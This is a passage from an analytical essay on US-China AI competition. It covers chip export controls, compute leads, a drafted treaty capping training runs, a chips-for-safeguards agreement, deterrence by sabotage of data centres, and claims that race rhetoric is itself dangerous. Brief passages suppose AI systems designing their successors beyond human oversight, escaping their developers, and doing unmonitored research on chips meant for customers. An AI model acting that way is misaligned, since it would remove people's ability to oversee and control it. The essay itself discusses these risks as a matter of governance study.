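The 31-fold figure is sensitive to the estimate of Chinese production, which is small and uncertain. If China made twice as many chips as the Institute expected, the advantage would fall to about 15-fold. The estimates that assume large sales to China would hardly change, but they depend on China being able to pay. At the reported price of $22,500 per B30A, the smallest of the three sales scenarios would cost Chinese buyers about $51 billion in one year. Alibaba plans to invest only slightly more than that in AI over three years. The Institute expects state subsidies to help, and notes that Chinese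 firms bought chipmaking machines on a huge scale in 2024 with government support.

The table also leaves out chips the two countries already have. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts total American compute at 9 to 12 times China's. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of world compute at about 15% and the share of all other countries except the United States at 10%, which leaves the United States with about 75%, or five times China's share.

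President Trump refused to sell China the B30A, but in December 2025 his administration decided to allow sales of the H200, from Nvidia's previous generation. According to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), H200s can train the same models as newer chips at about 50% higher cost. The report projected that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. The higher figure applies if American developers make full use of a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that only the newer chips support. With unlimited H200 sales, the US advantage would fall to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times.

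The number of chips sold therefore matters more than which model the government approves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the same point by contrasting sales of a few hundred thousand H200-class chips with sales of several million. By the Institute's conversion rate, two million H200s have about as much processing power as 530,000 B300s, or three times what it expected China to make for itself in 2026. The administration's January 2026 rule let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that the rule could still allow sales of as many as two million. It takes a middle position, in which the government permits sales but limits their total volume.

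### The case for selling

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. That July David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended sales of the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. He argued that a ban would hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

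Supporters of selling argue that it keeps China dependent on American chips. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, and most write for Nvidia's. While Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to rewrite their programs for Huawei's, so Huawei earns less and has fewer customers to find faults in its software. Nvidia, meanwhile, can spend part of its Chinese revenue on designing its next chips. If the United States stops selling, they argue, Huawei gets a protected home market and can use the profits to improve its products and then sell them abroad. Eventually China would no longer need American chips, and the United States would lose the leverage it gets from being able to withhold them.

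Dependence on foreign chips could also help safety. Frontier training runs keep growing, so a dependent country needs new chips every year, and the seller could make future sales conditional on safe behaviour. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if features built into chips turn out to be a good way of checking how people use them. China is unlikely to accept such checks on chips that it cannot buy.

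The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the strongest case that the controls do harm. It puts the cost of disruption to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, without showing how it reached that total, and expects smaller research budgets to hold the industry back over the next decade. China has also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The essay argues that controls shut China out of work on safety, and that global safeguards cannot succeed without it. It also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. It quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

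The Cairo Review essay proposes that the two governments negotiate, perhaps with looser controls on chips for running models to build trust. It does not propose unlimited sales. Its argument is mainly about avoiding conflict, while Nvidia's is about who supplies China.

Both camps can find support in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan promotes exports of what it calls the American AI technology stack (chips, models and software), but it also promises to deny advanced compute to foreign adversaries. Anthropic supports exports to trusted countries, so the dispute is about whether to sell to China. Amodei compares selling China chips so that American technology "wins" to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison holds only if the military uses of chips outweigh all others. The Cairo Review replies that China's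 leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. But an army can use a company's model without working with the company, particularly if anyone can download the model, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models, including to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Sales to other countries carry some risk too. Amodei worries that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres on their territory and run frontier models for their own purposes, though he thinks China is the greater danger because it also develops such models.

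### Would sales delay Chinese chipmaking?

In reply to the dependence argument, the Institute for Progress argues that selling American chips to China would mostly add to the country's supply. The sales would hurt Huawei only if they took away its customers, and Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it already has. The reports that the Institute cites estimate that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI processors come out usable, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's newest. Memory is also scarce, and the Institute expected China to produce enough in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which together have the computing power of 55,000 Nvidia B300s.

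Other forecasts also show Huawei far behind. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI disputes Huang's remark that China is "right behind us" and notes that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Huang wants to preserve that reliance.

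Beijing may not let American chip sales continue in any case. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, apparently to help domestic suppliers. China's big programmes to build a chip industry began years before the American controls, as Anthropic points out. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

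For the next few years, the evidence favours the Institute. The longer term is less clear, because a shortage of factory capacity is temporary. The forecasting firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. Once Huawei can fill most of its orders, losing sales to Nvidia will reduce its revenue.

How much the longer term matters depends on when AI becomes decisive. Amodei expects that to happen within a few years, before China can make frontier chips in quantity. Ding notes that Anthropic's expected date has already moved from 2026–27 to 2028. He found that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes even ten years to do so, the controls will have delayed China too early, and China may have an independent chip industry by the time the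 lead matters. The Cairo Review also questions the timing, but because the controls may help too late. It expects human-level AI soon, and notes that some supporters now admit the controls could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage.

The United States could also sell chips while withholding the machines that make them. The Institute wants to ban sales to China of any deep ultraviolet lithography machines that can make advanced AI chips, and to tighten controls on memory. Someone who favours chip sales could support both measures, since they would keep China dependent on imported chips for longer. Neither measure would stop those chips from being used to train frontier models.

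### Does compute decide the lead?

Developers need compute for research as well as training. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, which let it get more from each chip. On this view, a compute advantage compounds, especially once AI systems do much of the research.

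The formula for falling costs gives a rough estimate of the American lead if compute is China's only handicap. With an American advantage in compute of between 5 and 12 to 1, the lead should be 1.2 to 1.8 years if the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, or 8 to 13 months if it falls tenfold. In April, Chan estimated the lead at several months or more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. That prediction was too bold, but the lead in models does look shorter than the advantage in chips would suggest.

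Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers get round the controls by using smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. If so, stricter enforcement could lengthen the lead considerably, though only part of that enforcement would involve chips crossing a border. Another possibility is that catching up takes less compute than leading, because the follower already knows which methods work. In that case, denying the follower more chips would delay it less than the formula suggests.

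Lower spending also limits how much compute Chinese companies have. *Why America Wins* estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Multiplying the two gives a 6.4-fold gap in compute bought, most of it due to spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because Chinese companies might spend much more if they could buy the best chips.

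RAND argues that compute is valuable even when rivals have equally good models, because a country with more chips can run more copies of its models and use them across its economy. That is an economic and military advantage, but it does not give developers more time to work on safety.

### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Some safety work costs very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates are asking for would cost American developers perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with their tenfold advantage in compute. If costs fall fourfold a year, a 2% handicap sets a developer back by about five days, so competition with China is a poor reason to reject such rules. Such inexpensive measures do not need a two-year lead either. The lead matters if making a system safe means delaying it for months, and a company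 has much stronger commercial reasons to avoid a delay that long.

Even a long lead over China would not protect an American company from its American competitors. Amodei's plan depends on laws that restrain all of these companies, and he acknowledges that US policymakers have largely rejected both chip controls and regulation, partly because there is so much money to be made. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block any that fail. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, Anthropic says a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but does not describe any company using the time to delay a release.

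Ding questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk, but that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead.

Critics of the controls could make better use of the model's two-team case, where the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose controls lengthen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50% even though the leader is further ahead. The Cairo Review's warnings about Taiwan and attacks on data centres imply that controls raise enmity by at least that much. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a clear American lead to deter aggression.

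## Binding rivals by treaty or by threat

Anthropic hopes for an American lead of up to two years. If it takes decades to make the most advanced AI safe, that lead is far too short, and rivals will have to wait as well. Some researchers want to bind them by treaty. Others expect states to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to dominance.

### A treaty against large training runs

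In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, including Barnett, drafted a full treaty. They want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but left others free to continue, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

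Scher and his co-authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the safety research. Scher's team replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. The treaty's central rules limit how much compute anyone may use for training. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip first sold in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

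| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | 16 H100s reach 10²² in about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing | 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 used about 3×10²⁴ and Grok 4 about 5×10²⁶ |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a finished model | Banned | A tenth of the limit for a new model |

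Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, and a technical body could exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Limiting what models can do would be better, according to the draft, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The draft sets its cap below the current frontier on the expectation that better methods will make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more dangerous by the time a treaty takes effect.

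Within 120 days, members would have to house every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, in declared buildings that inspectors can enter. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Kimi K3 takes up roughly 1,500 gigabytes, so a server that holds the whole model in chip memory would need monitoring, but smaller open-weight models could still run on unmonitored machines.

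This arrangement leaves the chips intact, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training. With 100,000 H100s running at the speed the draft assumes, it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the time needed to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect inspection and the threat of force to be enough.

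A cap on compute alone would not hold AI back for long. As Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained under it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MIRI assumes in its draft, a model as capable as Grok 4 will fit under the cap in 5.7 years. If it falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, that will take 2.7 years. Members could lower the cap to compensate, but after five years of threefold gains it would have to be about 4×10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in three days.

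The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow them to be trained outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish any research that the technical body had prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so they think governments could keep track of many of the critical staff.

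These research limits look like the weakest part of the plan. One precedent in the draft is the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, though the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Another is the export rules on encryption, which failed. The draft itself says that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a rule, not that the rule will work. AI can also do research itself, on chips that are supposed to be running existing models for ordinary customers. In August 2025 Scher and his colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI development much this way, but warned that the problem would grow as models became more capable. Models have improved a great deal since then.

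Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states that refused to join. If members had credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The same would apply to members that cheated and to states that had left. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the danger had passed.

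Amodei objects to a general halt on the grounds that authoritarian governments would carry on. MIRI researchers answer that superintelligence would threaten those governments too, so leaders who understood the danger would want everyone to stop. That may be true, but both Washington and Beijing would have to believe it at the same time. The draft treaty's Executive Council also decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. Between the two countries, the treaty would therefore depend on what each could discover and threaten without the other's permission.

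### Chips in return for safeguards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder "Secure Chips Agreement" that would not cap training. Governments could import large numbers of the most advanced chips if they regulated their frontier developers and met standards set by an international agency, which would also check compliance. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. NPT members may export nuclear material only to states that comply with safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that keep the material in peaceful use.

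Belfield's plan would use export controls to enforce the agreement. At present Washington restricts sales to China mainly because China is a rival, and better safety rules in Beijing would not change that. Under the plan, a government could gain access to chips by supervising its developers properly, and would lose it by cheating. Members could enforce the agreement this way without using force, and fairly quickly, because chips go out of date within a few years. Only the supplier countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would need to take an active part. They would first register each advanced chip and audit its owners, then build security features into the chips, and finally refuse sales to countries that stayed outside the agreement.

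The MIRI draft also offers chips to countries that join, but it restricts the machines that make them more tightly, since a country could join, build factories and then leave. Any transfer of these machines would need the Executive Council's consent. The United States could therefore keep withholding ASML's best machines from China, and China could block their delivery to an American factory.

Belfield expected bipartisan support in Washington to sustain the export controls for the foreseeable future. The Trump administration has since allowed H200 sales to China. Once China can buy good chips without accepting safety conditions, it has little reason to accept those conditions later. A permanent ban also wastes this leverage, because a government that expects never to get the chips gains nothing by complying. The agreement needs strict controls with conditions that a government can meet.

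Belfield concedes that his plan would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and methods that need fewer chips. States such as the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divides countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not, as many have resented the NPT. The plan would also be much less useful if developers no longer needed huge clusters of the latest chips. The biggest gap is China, since Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies alone because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of spying. Such an agreement could stop the Emirates or Saudi Arabia from becoming a haven for unregulated training, but it would not give an American company any more time before a Chinese competitor caught up.

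### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, do not expect rivals to stop voluntarily. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, and so deter one another from trying.

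The argument for deterrence is that rivals would fear any state that alone had superintelligence. That state might invent weapons that made their nuclear forces useless, and they could not trust it to hold back. If it lost control of the system, its allies would be in danger too. Other states would therefore rather wreck the project than let it succeed, and a government that expected this would be less likely to try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the step most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. On this view, the long, secure lead that Anthropic wants could provoke an attack.

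For deterrence to work, states must see what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, since the largest data centres are so big and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and most AI companies have poor security. The threats must also be credible. A state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. Each side also needs some idea of what would provoke the other. MAIM's supporters want governments to discuss those limits in advance, develop ways to check on each other and build data centres far from cities. They deny calling for attacks, but they expect states to consider sabotage anyway and want them to do so under rules both sides understand.

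Threats against data centres do not deter terrorists who need only a copy of a model and a few chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want the great powers to cooperate to keep dangerous AI from them, by tracking advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, protecting model weights from theft and maintaining safeguards on models that the public can use. Rivals could agree on this because an engineered virus would threaten them all. But the plan cannot recover weights that are already public, and it is hard to combine with MAIM, because a company would have to keep criminals out while remaining open to a superpower's spies, who could steal the model as well as watch it.

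Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe their rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. At least a dozen American laboratories are building frontier models, many at several sites, and a breakthrough at any of them could come too quickly for spies to report it. A government might mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for dominance and attack it, or it might miss a real bid. Fear of an imminent attack would also give each side a reason to strike first.

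Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that agreed limits and better monitoring would reduce them. Their first point is right, but it doesn't show that MAIM would reduce the dangers. Governments that had prepared sabotage and promised to use it might act on a false alarm sooner than governments that had not. An intelligence recursion would also be hard to detect from outside, because companies already use AI in their research and satellites can't show how much of the work people still do.

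David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, warned that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set earlier limits if necessary. They add that limits need not be exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice such an attack, while a recursion might look like ordinary business.

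Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state whose AI project is sabotaged ends up in much the same position as if it had obeyed and given the project up. Suppose a government values success at 100, would have to spend 10 on the attempt, and expects sabotage to work 80% of the time. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, so the government goes ahead. If sabotage works 95% of the time, the attempt is worth −5 and the government gives up. For the threat to deter, sabotage therefore has to be very likely to work, or some further punishment has to follow.

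Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a government that cannot be deterred would have to spend heavily on defending its project, which would slow the project and reveal the government's intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow AI but doubts that it could stop it permanently. The paper also warns that if such spending made projects well protected against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects that heavily, but a government that fears sabotage has good reason to do so.

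### How far the nuclear comparison holds

These proposals all borrow from nuclear history. The comparison works best for production, because enriching uranium and training a frontier model both require scarce equipment and large sites that use a lot of power. The chip supply may be easier to control than the nuclear supply. Belfield reports that each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

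It works much less well for a finished model. Each nuclear bomb needs its own supply of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a thief with a bomb's design still has to find the material. A stolen model is ready to run, and copying it costs almost nothing. Inspectors also can't count the copies of a file the way they can count warheads.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure the difference between civilian and military material. Most reactor fuel contains up to about 5% of the fissile form of uranium, while weapons typically use about 90%. AI chips have no such marker, since the same chips can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model, and the same model can help defend a network or attack it. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing, which would require access to the computers of private companies and perhaps of armies.

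AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen several-fold every year. The IAEA opened in 1957, and according to Belfield, agreeing on a standard form of inspection took another thirteen years. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than a million-fold in that time.

Nuclear deterrence is stable when each side has weapons that would survive an attack, whereas MAIM depends on data centres being vulnerable to one. Wildeford criticises the parallel with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that victims would know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because states would act to prevent a threat, not to avenge an attack. They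 compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb.

Iran's nuclear programme is a better comparison, but not an encouraging one. Iran suffered a major cyberattack on its centrifuges in 2010, accepted limits on its programme in 2015 and still faced Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. It also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both have them. When the Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, it spied on the American project instead of sabotaging it, and built its own bomb.

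The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept some states from building nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built them, and North Korea joined and then left. The world has survived those failures. Scher and colleagues think it might not survive one failure with superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work much better than the one it is modeled on. It would also need governments to be as frightened as they were in the 1960s. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented intrusion, because they believed the risk of nuclear war was unacceptable. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at a third or more. Governments have had no comparable scare over superintelligence.

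## The view that talk of a race is the danger

People who would withhold chips from China, bind it by treaty or threaten its data centres mostly assume that it would build superintelligence if it could. Other writers see little sign that China is trying to, and they fear that Americans will start a race by repeatedly saying that one is under way.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished a race to develop AI from the rhetoric of a race. Either can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely, so the rhetoric can do harm even when it is wrong. For example, the American missile scare of the late 1950s was mistaken but was still followed by a build-up. They thought the rhetoric about AI had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the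 world in AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as writing that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He does see a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people, but it is mainly between American companies.

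He also worries that governments don't agree on what is at stake. Some officials want AGI because they expect it to give their country a lasting advantage over the rest of the world. Others regard that as fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important technology, so they support some of the same policies. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed that much about what a bomb could do.

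Few people in this camp deny that the United States and China compete. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* accepts that the competition is real but questions whether there is a point at which one side wins for good. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### The evidence that China is not racing

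In The Wire China later in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and consider today's methods promising but probably inadequate. They wrote that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Beijing instead promotes the use of AI across the economy through its AI+ Initiative, partly so that China can rely less on cheap exports.

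Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, adds that the AI+ Initiative mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this phrase may mean less than American readers suppose, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world by spreading widely.

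The 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington also looks fairly ordinary. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the plan's 2030 target for the size of China's AI industry was only a little above a commercial forecast for the Chinese market. But the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing wants now.

Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that many people who promote the race story benefit from it. Transformer gives the example of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer also cites a website, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that warned in 2024 that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China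 take the lead. But not everyone had a financial motive. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers worried about catastrophic risk, and discloses that its own main funder financed two of the think tanks involved. A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, so their motives matter less than what China is doing.

### How the belief could come true

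*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing but may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. In July 2025 President Trump declared that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). Chinese officials who hear this, and who cannot buy the best chips, have to plan for a rival that openly seeks dominance. If they respond by speeding up, Americans will take it as proof that America was right about the race.

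Race talk can also weaken the people in China who want restraint. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing the United States as racing for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. If such measures and talk make the two sides more hostile, the race model of Armstrong and colleagues implies a higher chance of disaster, even if neither side becomes more capable.

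*Counter considerations on AI arms races* says that supporters of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, so American restraint would gain nothing. The evidence for the feedback loop is thin, consisting of a conference remark and some forecasts. China has also influenced the United States, since American fears grew out of China's 2017 plan. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China today, it had still not visibly started to race by late 2026, after four years of chip controls and plenty of American boasting. That weakens both sides' arguments, because it suggests that China is not set on racing regardless of what the United States does and is not easily provoked into it.

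### Loosening rules to stay ahead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether a country that drops safety rules to win the AI race would become more secure. He does not try to settle whether the race is real. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters reason that the first country to reach the most powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage, and that rules slow developers down. They conclude that a government should remove the rules now and write better ones later, from a position of strength. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

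Abiri finds a weaker version of this in China. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a draft requirement that all such services obtain a licence before release, but kept security assessments and strict limits on content.

A simple example shows why two governments might both drop their rules and regret it. Suppose a state gains 3 points by getting ahead while its rival loses 3, and each state that drops its rules creates extra danger that takes 2 points from both countries. If neither drops its rules, both score 0. If only one does, it scores 1 and its rival scores −5. If both do, neither gets ahead and both score −4. Each state scores higher by dropping its rules whatever the other does, so both end up with −4.

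Abiri believes that governments greatly overestimate the value of getting ahead. If getting ahead is worth only 1 point, a state that drops its rules while its rival keeps its own scores −1, so it would do better to keep them. If the rival has dropped its rules, the state scores −3 by keeping its own and −4 by dropping them. On these numbers, regulation is worthwhile for a government even without a treaty.

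Abiri thinks the gain is small because leads are short. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a gap in test scores doesn't measure a lead in time, and even a short lead could be decisive if AI systems began designing their successors, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules barely slow development, because they reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Much of the research behind this claim is about environmental regulation, which reviewers have found generally has small effects on competitiveness, but the effects may be different for AI.

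The harm, by contrast, would be shared. Abiri expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, and then to give many more people access to help with biological weapons. In the long term he fears AGI that nobody can control. An engineered virus would spread beyond the country whose model helped design it, and an AI system that had escaped its developers would also cross borders. This part of his argument holds even if leads in AI last longer than he thinks.

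### What China says, and who says it

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. It calls for shared technical standards and "global solidarity" to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say Beijing treats governance and development as inseparable. This approach leaves room for talks on safety, but a body based in Shanghai would also give China more say over the rules.

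Chinese officials see the chip controls as an attempt to contain China. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing other countries' development. He has a point about motives, since better safety rules in Beijing would not get the controls lifted. Supporters such as Amodei also want the controls for safety, but Beijing would see little difference if the controls keep China behind.

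China's main contact point for foreign safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of scientists and policy experts launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. As of June 2025, CnAISDA did not test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, though some of its members did. Singer and colleagues judge that its leaders sincerely worry about catastrophe, but that the government probably supports it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. The United States has made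 contact harder by putting a CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on an export blacklist.

"China" therefore covers people who want different things. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that officials were concerned about AI producing "unhealthy" or "illegal" information. It also quotes scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, who compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. Scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Yao and Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing AGI institute, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

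The developers are the most ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said that they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

### Evidence on the other side

In a June 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson treats the superpower race as real and barely controlled. Some of what Chinese leaders say supports him. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips. After DeepSeek released R1, its founder met Xi and Li, and Singer and colleagues saw "unmistakable urgency" in the leadership's push to develop AI.

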